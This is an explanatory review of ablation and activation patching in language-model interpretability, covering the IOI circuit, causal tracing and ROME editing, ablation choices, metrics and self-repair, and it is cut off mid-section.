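# Ablation and activation patching: which methods support causal claims about neural networks

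## What does replacing an activation show?

Ablation and activation patching are methods for finding out which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. In both, a researcher runs the network on an input, overwrites one of its activations (a number or vector the network computes internally), lets the rest of the computation continue, and looks at how the output changes. Ablation overwrites the activation to remove the information it carries. Activation patching overwrites it with the value that the same activation took on a different input; some papers call this an interchange intervention. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can understand. Most of the experiments discussed here concern language models.

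Researchers use these experiments to argue for four kinds of claim, which are easy to run together:

- An intervention has an effect: overwriting this activation, on these inputs, changes the output.
- A component (any part of the network that one can intervene on) matters in the intact model: it contributes to the behaviour when nobody is intervening.
- A circuit, meaning a subset of components and connections said to carry out the behaviour, is complete: it includes everything the model uses.
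- An explanation of the mechanism is correct: the components compute what the researcher thinks they compute.

A single patching experiment measures the effect of an intervention. Each of the other claims needs further assumptions or experiments, and different methods can support different claims.

### Transformers and the three runs

Nearly all of this work uses transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector. At each token position that vector begins a running sum, the residual stream, which every later component reads from and adds to. Attention heads move information between positions, so that a head working at the last word of a sentence can copy something from a name near the beginning. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) work on one position at a time. For token i and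 layer l, the update is

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where h is the residual stream, a is the combined output of the layer's attention heads and m is the output of its MLP. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and then into probabilities for the next token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that much of this literature studies, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

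Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard patching experiment with a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". It takes three runs of the model:

1. Clean run: the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. Corrupted run: the model processes the Colosseum prompt, and the researcher records the output, which should be "Rome".
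3. Patched run: the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run.

If the answer flips to "Paris", the patched activation carried enough information about the Eiffel Tower to change it. More often the answer shifts only part of the way, so the size of the shift matters. A common measure is the logit difference (LD), here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", rescaled as

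effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. Repeating the patched run for every head or every MLP layer shows where patching has an effect.

Ablation follows the same pattern with a different replacement value. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resample ablation sets it to its value on another input. Zero is the simplest choice, but it is arbitrary. Later components may depend on the activation's average value as a constant offset, and setting the activation to zero then disrupts them in a way unrelated to the information under study. Mean ablation removes only what varies across the dataset, so the choice of dataset determines what it removes.

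### The indirect object circuit

The best-known product of these methods is a circuit in GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

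The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 attention heads, which they describe as carrying out a short algorithm: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. Several heads detect the repetition of "John". Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") pass that signal to the final position, where it lowers the attention that other heads pay to "John". Three name movers then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers also attend to the right name but lower its score, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Eight backup name movers, as a group, take over the copying only when a researcher ablates the regular name movers. Four of them closely resemble name movers, and the other four behave in various other ways. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell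 by only 5%.

"Interpretability in the Wild" tested its circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) by mean-ablating every attention head outside it. The averages came from sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over IOI sentences would still have carried the information that one name repeats. The circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, a measure of the circuit's faithfulness.

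A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Suppose a model contains two copies of the same circuit and either one is enough to do the task. One copy alone is perfectly faithful, but it leaves out half of what the model uses. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same subset of heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the damage, which should match if the circuit is complete. It matched for random subsets and for whole classes of heads, but a greedy search for bad cases found subsets where the two differed by as much as 3.09, out of an original logit difference of 3.56. So the 26 heads can do most of the task on these sentences, but the evidence that they are everything the model uses is much weaker.

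### Noising and denoising

The Eiffel Tower experiment copies clean activations into a corrupted run to find which ones restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this denoising. Noising, their term for the reverse, copies corrupted activations into a clean run to find which ones break the behaviour. Resample ablation is another name for noising. Denoising and noising can pick out different components.

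Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a toy circuit in which components A and B feed into C, and only C connects to the output. All three are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run.

In a circuit where C = A AND B, denoising A switches A on in a run where B is still off, so C stays off. Denoising B fails for the same reason, so only denoising C restores the behaviour. Noising A switches A off in a run where B is on, which is enough to switch C off. The same is true of B, so noising finds all three components.

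If C = A OR B, the pattern reverses. Denoising A switches C on regardless of B, whereas noising A leaves C on because B is still on.

| Circuit | Denoising restores the behaviour at | Noising breaks the behaviour at |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C only | A, B and C |
| C = A OR B | A, B and C | C only |

Denoising thus tests sufficiency, or whether a clean value at this one place is enough to produce the behaviour when everything else is corrupted. Noising tests necessity, or whether the behaviour persists when only this place lacks a clean value. A component can pass either test and fail the other. For instance, name movers and their backups come close to an OR gate, which is why ablating the name movers had so little effect.

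Denoising can identify a component that information passes through, even if earlier components produced that information. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron, one layer later, that responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, while denoising identifies only the neuron. The neuron's clean output already contains the result of everything upstream, so once it is restored, the other components don't need to be.

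The results of both tests also depend on the pair of prompts. "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" differ only in the landmark. Patching between them can find components that process the landmark, but not those that register that the text is English or that a place name should come next, because their activations hardly differ between the two runs. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would find components that track language. Patching between prompts ending in "in the city of" and "in the country of" would find components that select which attribute of the landmark to recall. When a paper reports that a component is necessary or sufficient, the claim applies only to the difference between the prompts it used, even if the paper doesn't state this.

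### Tracing and editing facts

Factual recall was an early test of how much one can conclude from a map of patching effects. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied where a language model stores a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising that needs only one prompt. They ran the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again after adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which usually stops the model from answering "Seattle". In a third set of runs, they kept the noise but restored one internal state at a time to its value from the first run. The resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle" is that state's indirect effect.

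Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, raised it by 8.7 points. A strong effect just before the output was expected, but the effect at this earlier site was a new finding. MLP layers had a much larger effect there than attention, with a peak of 6.6 points compared with 1.6. Zhang and Nanda later found that the height and sharpness of the peak depend on the kind of corruption, the metric and the number of layers restored together. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject while the model processes the subject's last token. They also conjectured that any one of those layers could store a given fact equally well.

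They then built an editing method on that conclusion, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME. It treats a weight matrix W inside one MLP layer as a memory that maps key vectors to value vectors. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME

- takes as the key k the layer's internal activation at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over several contexts;
- searches by gradient descent for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" when v replaces the layer's output;
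- changes W by a rank-one update so that Wk = v, with as little disturbance as possible to the other associations in the matrix.

The edits worked well. Meng and colleagues tested them on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements they wrote for the purpose. The edited GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer on nearly all edited prompts and on 96.4% of paraphrases, and it kept the right answer for 75.4% of prompts about similar subjects. Of the layers and tokens they tried, ROME worked best in the middle layers at the last subject token, roughly the location that tracing had identified. They took this as confirmation that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

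That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits to a particular fact work better at layers where tracing shows a strong effect for that fact. They used 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. For each fact, they computed the tracing effect at every layer, restoring five adjacent MLP layers at a time. They also used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn, and scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

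The tracing effect was almost unrelated to edit success. Their correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. In a regression, the choice of edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%.

These figures need some care because ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation in success for tracing to explain, and much of what the layer explained is probably the failure of edits at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also repeated the analysis with three other editing procedures and with four variants of the task, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. On average, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance, which left much of it unexplained, yet tracing added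 at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most in a variant designed to resemble it as closely as possible, where the edit had to make the model give the true answer to a prompt with a noised subject. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing result to choose a layer.

### What survives

Hase and colleagues still see value in tracing. They argue that it shows where representations carry information about a fact during a forward pass, and they credit it with revealing the role of early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token. They treat where to change the weights to best alter the answer as a separate question. To explain why edits succeed at layers where tracing finds little, they suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". This is consistent with the conjecture of Meng and colleagues that the middle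 layers are interchangeable, but it counts against treating a successful edit as proof of where a fact is stored.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, extended that last point to a different behaviour, truthfulness. Earlier work had used probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a seven-billion-parameter model, and had made the model more truthful by editing those heads. With the original editing recipe, Wang and Veitch found that the selected heads clearly beat random ones. They then used a training procedure to search for the best possible edit at a given set of heads. With this procedure, editing the selected heads worked about as well as training all of the heads to be truthful, and so did editing random sets of 16. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were as effective on their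 own, and the probes had rated none of those five highly. The selected heads' original advantage seems to have come from the editing recipe. This experiment did not use patching to choose the heads, so it is not evidence against tracing itself. But it does show that a successful edit gives little support to a localization claim, at least when nobody has tried equally good edits elsewhere.

More recent work on choosing layers mostly agrees with Hase and colleagues. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) compared editing each fact at its own best layer with editing every fact at one fixed layer, across three models and five datasets. The fixed layer usually performed almost as well. On the dataset where it did worst with GPT-2 XL, the fixed layer reached an accuracy of 0.83, compared with 0.89 for individually chosen layers and 0.69 for a layer chosen by causal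 tracing. They chose the fixed layer using the test data, which somewhat inflates its results, but layers chosen on separate data generally performed well too. Despite the criticism, some papers still use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit, including *Moir* (2026).

Some evidence suggests that tracing can help show where to edit. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), which covers models that take speech as input, reports that edits worked better at layers and word positions with higher tracing effects. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that fill in masked tokens in any order. In LLaDA, tracing effects and edit success were closely correlated across layers (rank correlation .98). In Dream, the two diverged after the early-to-middle layers, and Park and Jo chose the layers to edit by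 trying them. These comparisons average over facts, as the original one did. Tracing can identify roughly the right region of a model without helping to decide where to edit a particular fact, so the positive results and those of Hase and colleagues can both be right.

The editing results undermine the step from "restoring this activation brings back the answer" to "the model stores this fact in the weights here, so this is the place to change it". That step is risky because a clean activation carries forward whatever earlier layers have computed, as the toy "Nobel Peace" circuit shows. The measured effect still stands, and so does the more modest claim that early-to-middle MLP layers matter for factual recall in the intact model. Ablation also supports that claim. When Park and Jo set blocks of MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in otherwise clean runs, the damage closely followed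 the tracing profile in both LLaDA and Dream (rank correlations of .95 and .98). This is evidence about a region, averaged over many facts, and tracing results for single facts are much less stable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that causal tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 12, 16 or 20 of the same model, depending on the prompt's wording.

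## How much does the result depend on the replacement value, the corrupted prompt and the metric?

Anyone who runs a patching experiment has to choose which component to patch, what value to insert, how to corrupt the prompt and how to score the output. The last three choices affect the conclusions, though researchers often treat them as minor settings. Two of the best-known conclusions they affect are the faithfulness of the IOI circuit and the role of middle MLP layers in factual recall.

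### What each replacement removes

Zero ablation removes everything a component writes, including any constant offset that later components rely on. Mean ablation keeps the offset but can insert a value that no input produces.

Suppose an attention head outputs a fixed offset plus one vector when "John" repeats in an IOI sentence, and the same offset plus the opposite vector when "Mary" repeats. The two vectors cancel in the head's mean output, leaving only the offset, which later components may never have received on its own.

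Resample ablation avoids this problem, because a real prompt, the donor, produced the inserted value. But the value also carries information from the donor. If the donor repeats "Mary", the head now signals the wrong name, which can do more damage than no signal. The result varies from donor to donor. Even a natural value can be inconsistent with the other components, which are still processing the original prompt.

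The developers of causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of circuits, object that mean ablation can take the model off-distribution (into states unlike any that occur in ordinary use), affects performance unpredictably, and removes variation the model may need. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation anyway. It acknowledges that mean ablation is a weaker test than resampling, but reports that it leads to much more complete circuits than activation patching. One likely reason is that a patch from a closely matched prompt leaves in place whatever the two prompts share.

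### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can hurt performance. Deletion removes information about the input that the model needed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or receives a combination of signals it never met in training. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they replace component A with the constant that does the least damage:

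a* = argmin over a of E[ L( M(x; A = a), M(x) ) ]

Here M(x) is the intact model's output on prompt x, M(x; A = a) is its output with A fixed at a, L measures how far apart the two outputs are, and E is the average over the task's prompts. They find a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

The best constant, a*, is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about any particular one. It also never does more damage than zero ablation, mean ablation or resampling from a random prompt. Zero and the mean are constants too, so neither can do less damage than a*. Random resampling does the average damage of many constants, and the best constant can't do more damage than the average. Li and Janson therefore attribute any extra damage from those methods to spoofing.

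One study measured how much ablating each attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small hurt its performance on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. In the table, a matched prompt is the same sentence with different names.

| Method | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with matched-prompt resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
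| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample, random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Resample, matched prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, a different replacement value that also contained no information about the input would have avoided nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation. Zero ablation also ranked the components quite differently from matched-prompt resampling, so the two methods' results differ in more than scale.

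Optimal ablation also makes small circuits look better. With 1,000 edges (connections between components) left intact, the best circuit under optimal ablation had 32% less loss than the best one under matched-prompt resampling, and 62% less than the best one under mean ablation. Li and Janson also compared the hand-built IOI circuit with circuits found by a search algorithm. The best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss than the hand-built one under optimal ablation, while even smaller circuits had 84–85% less under the other methods. They take this as support for optimal ablation, since researchers had built the manual circuit from a detailed understanding of the model. The argument holds only if the manual circuit does contain the important parts.

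Optimal ablation measures how well the model could do without a component's information, which may differ from what the component contributes in the intact model. If a head supplies a useful constant, for example, a* can supply it instead, so the method doesn't count that contribution. In a circuit test, the vector fitted for each ablated component might also help the remaining components perform the task. The method also takes a lot of compute, and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, notes that it becomes intractable as models grow.

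### One circuit, many scores

The IOI circuit's original faithfulness score of 87% came from one combination of settings: mean ablation of whole heads, with each circuit head left intact only at the token positions where the circuit uses it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit and varied the settings:

- Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially.
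- Resampling instead of using the mean lowered it, although the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole heads.
- Ablating at every token position, rather than only at those the circuit leaves out, also lowered it.

Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name by more than the full model did. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning it favoured the wrong name. The version closest to the original hypothesis, with edges and specific token positions, had a median well above 100%. Miller and colleagues argue that such scores would have made the original researchers less confident in the circuit and might have led them to include different edges.

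The score depended even on details of the calculation. It rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean activations, and it was substantially higher when Miller and colleagues computed a percentage for each prompt and averaged the percentages than when they averaged the logit differences first.

Scores also varied widely between prompts with the same settings. The interquartile range reached 50%, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. These outliers are weak evidence about the circuit, because such extreme ratios can arise when the full model barely prefers either name. The spread among ordinary prompts is a bigger problem, because an average near 100% can combine prompts where the circuit overshoots with prompts where it fails.

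Testing edges instead of whole components can raise or lower the score. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters copy a token from earlier in a sequence. They tested the set of edges shared by circuits from several versions of the task. Accuracy was 0.22 to 0.85 higher when they preserved every outgoing connection of the selected components than when they preserved only the selected edges. In the IOI experiments, the stricter edge test gave the higher score. Cutting more connections can remove harmful ones as well as useful ones, so researchers can't correct for this choice by simply lowering the component score.

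### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task a circuit has to perform. Their best evidence comes from X-Proportion, a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because its weights were compiled from a program rather than trained. At each position in a string, it outputs the proportion of previous characters that are "x".

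One edge runs from the input to the attention head in the second layer. The model uses this edge only for each token's position, and the positions are the same in every string. Resampling from another string therefore leaves the positional information and the output unchanged, so by this test the edge is not part of the circuit. Zero ablation erases the positional information and breaks the computation, so by that test the edge is essential.

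Both answers are correct, but they differ on whether working out a token's position is part of the task. An earlier evaluation did not account for this difference. It used resampling, or approximations to it, to search for circuits, but compared the results with a "ground truth" based on zero ablation, and all three of its search algorithms appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues changed the ground truth to match the ablation used in the search, and adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

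The same problem affects comparisons on real models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists MIB benchmark scores for one circuit-finding algorithm on Llama 3.1. The algorithm's average error was 0.08 with matched-prompt resampling and 0.15 with mean ablation. But MIB also scores every circuit with matched-prompt resampling, which gives the resampling version an advantage.

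This explanation works well for information that is constant across prompts. If a researcher wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, zero ablation can reveal it, while mean ablation leaves it in place. But the explanation doesn't account for all the variation that Miller and colleagues found. Changing the order of averaging or the number of prompts behind a mean doesn't define a new task in any useful sense. And if Li and Janson are right about spoofing, some of the extra damage from zero ablation comes from disrupting the model. When two ablations give different results, a researcher needs further evidence, such as a check on whether the removed information is constant across prompts, to tell whether the ablations define different tasks or one of them is disrupting the model.

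Results on larger models suggest that the ablation value matters less when most of the model stays intact. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) removed circuits from five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. For circuits made of heads and MLP layers, the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 across six tasks. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the two methods did similar damage when used to knock out five heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

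Faithfulness tests keep the circuit and ablate everything else, and the choice of replacement value can completely change the result. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) examined circuits for completing Python documentation in models trained further to concentrate the behaviour in fewer connections. The circuits worked under matched-prompt resampling. Under mean ablation, those in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Circuits in models without the extra training were similarly sensitive when they excluded a comparable share of edges. This fits with sensitivity growing as more of the model is ablated, but there are exceptions. In GPT-2 small, zero ablation changed the ranking of components even when Li and Janson ablated them one at a time.

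The choice of replacement value can also affect which components a circuit includes. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) found notable differences between circuits discovered with mean and zero ablation, even when the zero-ablated circuits performed their task well. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore defines an evaluated circuit partly by what gets replaced and where the replacement values come from.

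An effect can lose statistical significance under a different ablation because the data are noisier. Makou and colleagues tested whether edges found only with tokens of a certain frequency were more useful for those tokens. With resampling, they found a small advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy, significant in every model. With mean ablation, it was not significant in any model, and with zero ablation, it disappeared. They attribute the advantage to resampling. But in the three largest models, the estimated advantage was larger under mean ablation than under resampling (0.068 instead of 0.016 in one case), so it probably lost significance there because the data were noisier. Zero ablation left those models close to chance, with little room for an advantage to appear.

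### Gaussian noise and swapped tokens

Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts either with Gaussian noise, as in causal tracing, or by swapping the subject for a similar one, as in the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts. Using 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, they restored MLP outputs at the subject's last token, five layers at a time. The effect of restoring them peaked clearly around layer 16 under noise, but the peak was barely visible with swapped subjects. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher under noise.

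To find out why, they studied the IOI circuit and corrupted the second mention of the repeated name. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. Replacing the second mention with the other name preserved this pattern but switched the roles of the two names. Adding noise instead reduced the weight on the right name to 0.26, with 0.21 on the other name.

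Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model off-distribution. A swapped prompt is an ordinary sentence, so the model processes it with its usual mechanisms. Noisy embeddings are unlike anything from training, and they may break mechanisms unrelated to the missing information. Restoring a component could then look ineffective because later components no longer work properly, or important because it repairs damage the noise caused.

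The attention weights alone are not conclusive, because a model that has lost track of which name repeats should divide its attention between the two names even if every head is working normally. In a more convincing second experiment, restoring the S-inhibition heads, which reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name, fully recovered the logit difference after a swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but recovered only 0.49 after noise. One early head that normally helps with the task also appeared harmful under noise.

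Even so, Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative and explicitly do not claim that results from noise are illusory or overly inflated. Swapping produced sharper peaks than noise on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J. The two corruptions also remove different information. Noise can disrupt components that detect "this is a landmark", while a swap leaves them almost unchanged. This smaller difference between the clean and swapped prompts could partly explain a weaker peak under swapping.

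Li and Janson tried another form of corruption, replacing the subject's embeddings with constants fitted to make restoration work as well as possible. In GPT-2 XL, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the final token then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with a peak of 20.2% with noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered only 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% with noise. The fitting favours high peaks but can't explain the lower values elsewhere, so noise seems to have made the important layers harder to pick out in this case.

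The result also depends on which word is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name movers when they changed the second "John" in an IOI sentence. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every technique found all three. Heimersheim and Nanda attribute such differences to what each corruption changes. Ending the sentence with "Mary" instead of "John" changes which name is the right answer. Ending it with "Alice" leaves no repeated name, which reveals components that detect whether any name repeats. They recommend small changes for exploring a model and broad ones for checking a finished circuit.

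Zhang and Nanda, who tested models of up to six billion parameters, recommend swapping tokens whenever suitable pairs exist and using noise otherwise. Researchers still use noise on newer models, as Park and Jo did on masked diffusion models. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that three common interventions besides noise also produced off-distribution activations, even when the model's behaviour looked right. Part of the instability may come from interaction effects, which *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes as growing with the distance between the clean and patched activations.

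### Choosing a metric

Scoring a patch by probability can miss components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda show this with the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. After a token swap, the model gave the original right name an average probability of 0.03. Restoring a harmful head can lower that probability only to zero, so its effect can't be worse than −0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average, so a negative name mover had to score below −0.027, which meant pushing the probability almost to zero. One of the two scored −0.022, so probability missed it, while the logit difference detected both.

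Probability was worse at detecting harmful heads when the corruption was stronger. With three unrelated names in the sentence, the original name's probability fell to 0.0005, and the metric missed both harmful heads. Noise left the probability at 0.13, so harmful heads had more room to lower it. The best metric therefore depends partly on the corruption.

Probability also exaggerates some effects. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a token's logit could raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability. In the factual recall experiments, the choice of metric changed which positions looked important. With swapped tokens, the subject's last token had 4.33 times the total effect of its middle tokens by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference. With noise, the ratio by logit difference was 0.77, so the middle tokens had more effect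 overall. Logit difference therefore gives weaker support to the claim that factual recall is concentrated at the last subject token.

The logit difference can mislead because it can rise without any increase in the right answer's logit. Suppose the corrupted Colosseum prompt gives "Rome" a logit of 14 and "Paris" a logit of 10, a difference of −4. If a patch damages the model and lowers "Rome" to 11 but leaves "Paris" unchanged, the difference rises to −1. With a clean difference of 4, the patch appears to restore 3/8 of the behaviour. This is a particular risk in denoising, where the corrupted model usually starts confident in the wrong answer. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers' logits separately.

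They still trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree. It can measure effects too small to change accuracy, and it isn't affected by components that raise both answers' logits equally. A head that makes every name more likely would increase the probability of "Mary" in an IOI sentence, but it wouldn't help the model choose between "Mary" and "John".

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output distribution with the one from the clean run:

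KL = Σ P_clean(t) × log( P_clean(t) / P_patched(t) )

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary, and a value of 0 means that the distributions are identical. If a circuit leaves out some helpful heads and all of the harmful ones, the errors can cancel and the logit difference can look perfect. KL divergence helps here because it penalizes departures in either direction, including when a circuit is too confident. However, it also picks up changes unrelated to the task, such as a shift between two other plausible next words.

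### Patching several layers at once

Studies of factual recall often restore a window of neighbouring layers together, because the effects of single layers are small. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of patching a whole window of MLP layers in GPT-2 XL with the sum of the effects of patching each layer separately. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original causal tracing work, the peak effect of joint patching was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The single-layer peak, at layer 15, was fairly weak.

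Using probability as the metric could explain some of this gap, since several small increases in a logit can together raise a probability sharply. But joint patching typically gave a peak at least 20% higher with the other metrics and corruptions too. Zhang and Nanda suggest that restoring a whole window also stops corrupted information from entering between its layers, or that the layers together perform a computation that none can do alone. In either case, a peak for a five-layer window is evidence about those five layers together, and the layer at its centre may have little effect when patched by itself.

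## When does a component's score misstate its importance?

Even with a sensible replacement value, prompt pair and metric, a patching score can misstate a component's importance because other components respond to the patch. Ablating a head changes the residual stream that later heads and MLP layers receive, so their outputs change too. If those changes offset part of the damage, the head looks less important than its own output would suggest. Researchers call this compensation self-repair, or the hydra effect.

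### Direct and total effects

A component's total effect is the change in the model's output when a researcher overwrites the component's activation and lets all later components respond. Its direct effect is the change when the researcher overwrites the activation but keeps every later component's output as it was in the intact run. Ordinary ablation measures the total effect. The direct effect is easy to compute in a transformer because the final residual stream is a sum of component outputs. If the final normalization step is held fixed, researchers can calculate how much each output adds to the correct answer's logit.

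*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple example. A head adds x to a logit, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The head's direct effect is x, its total effect is 0.3x, and the 0.7x difference is self-repair.

A head's total effect measures how much removing the head changes the model's output, and its direct effect measures what the head itself writes to that output. Both measurements can be correct even when they differ. A small total effect doesn't prove that the head does little in the intact model. A small direct effect can also mislead, since early layers often have almost no direct effect but still matter because later layers use what they write.

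### How much of the damage do models repair?

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured the direct and total effects of ablation in a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They resample-ablated whole attention layers on 1,209 factual prompts, taking replacement values from 15 other prompts each time. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since an ablation should also disrupt later layers. At middle layers, where repair was strongest, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit.

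In one example of self-repair, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. Wang and colleagues had suggested that the backup heads in GPT-2 small came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it.

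Rushing and Nanda tested a smaller intervention, resampling one head at a time, on ordinary text from the models' training data. Many heads in later layers still showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so that ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. They identified two mechanisms:

- Normalization: before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. A head that supports the answer tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it shrinks the stream. The division then amplifies everything else, including other components' support for the answer. This made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, a figure that Rushing and Nanda treat as a rough indication.
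- Erasure neurons: a few neurons subtract from the logit that the head supports, and subtract less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, the final MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, yet a single one made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Which neurons did this varied between prompts.

Self-repair through normalization is partly a product of the ablation method. For one head in Pythia-160M, zero ablation shrank the residual stream on every token Rushing and Nanda examined, while resample ablation shrank it on 91% of them. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization factor fixed. They also argue that self-repair does limited harm to circuit discovery, because a few components have far larger effects than the rest and would stand out even after a large reduction. Components with borderline effects are more likely to be missed.

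### Released opposition or new support

In the 0.7x example, the later component was already subtracting before the ablation, so there is no special reaction to damage, although the term "self-repair" suggests one. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that this existing subtraction explains self-repair in general.

They had four models with seven to nine billion parameters judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. Instead of simply ablating these neurons, Ahmad and colleagues varied their signal on a scale λ. At +1, a neuron has its normal value. At −1, it has its value on a matched statement of the opposite kind, and 0 is halfway between. For each later direction (a neuron, or another fixed direction in the weights), they fitted a line:

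contribution to the right answer = b + γλ

A negative γ marks a counterweight, which opposes the core more as the core's signal gets stronger. Of the 81 directions the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, which pass the signal on. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two others, explaining 65–91% of the variance depending on the model. A backup that switched on only once the signal had dropped far enough would have produced a bend rather than a straight line.

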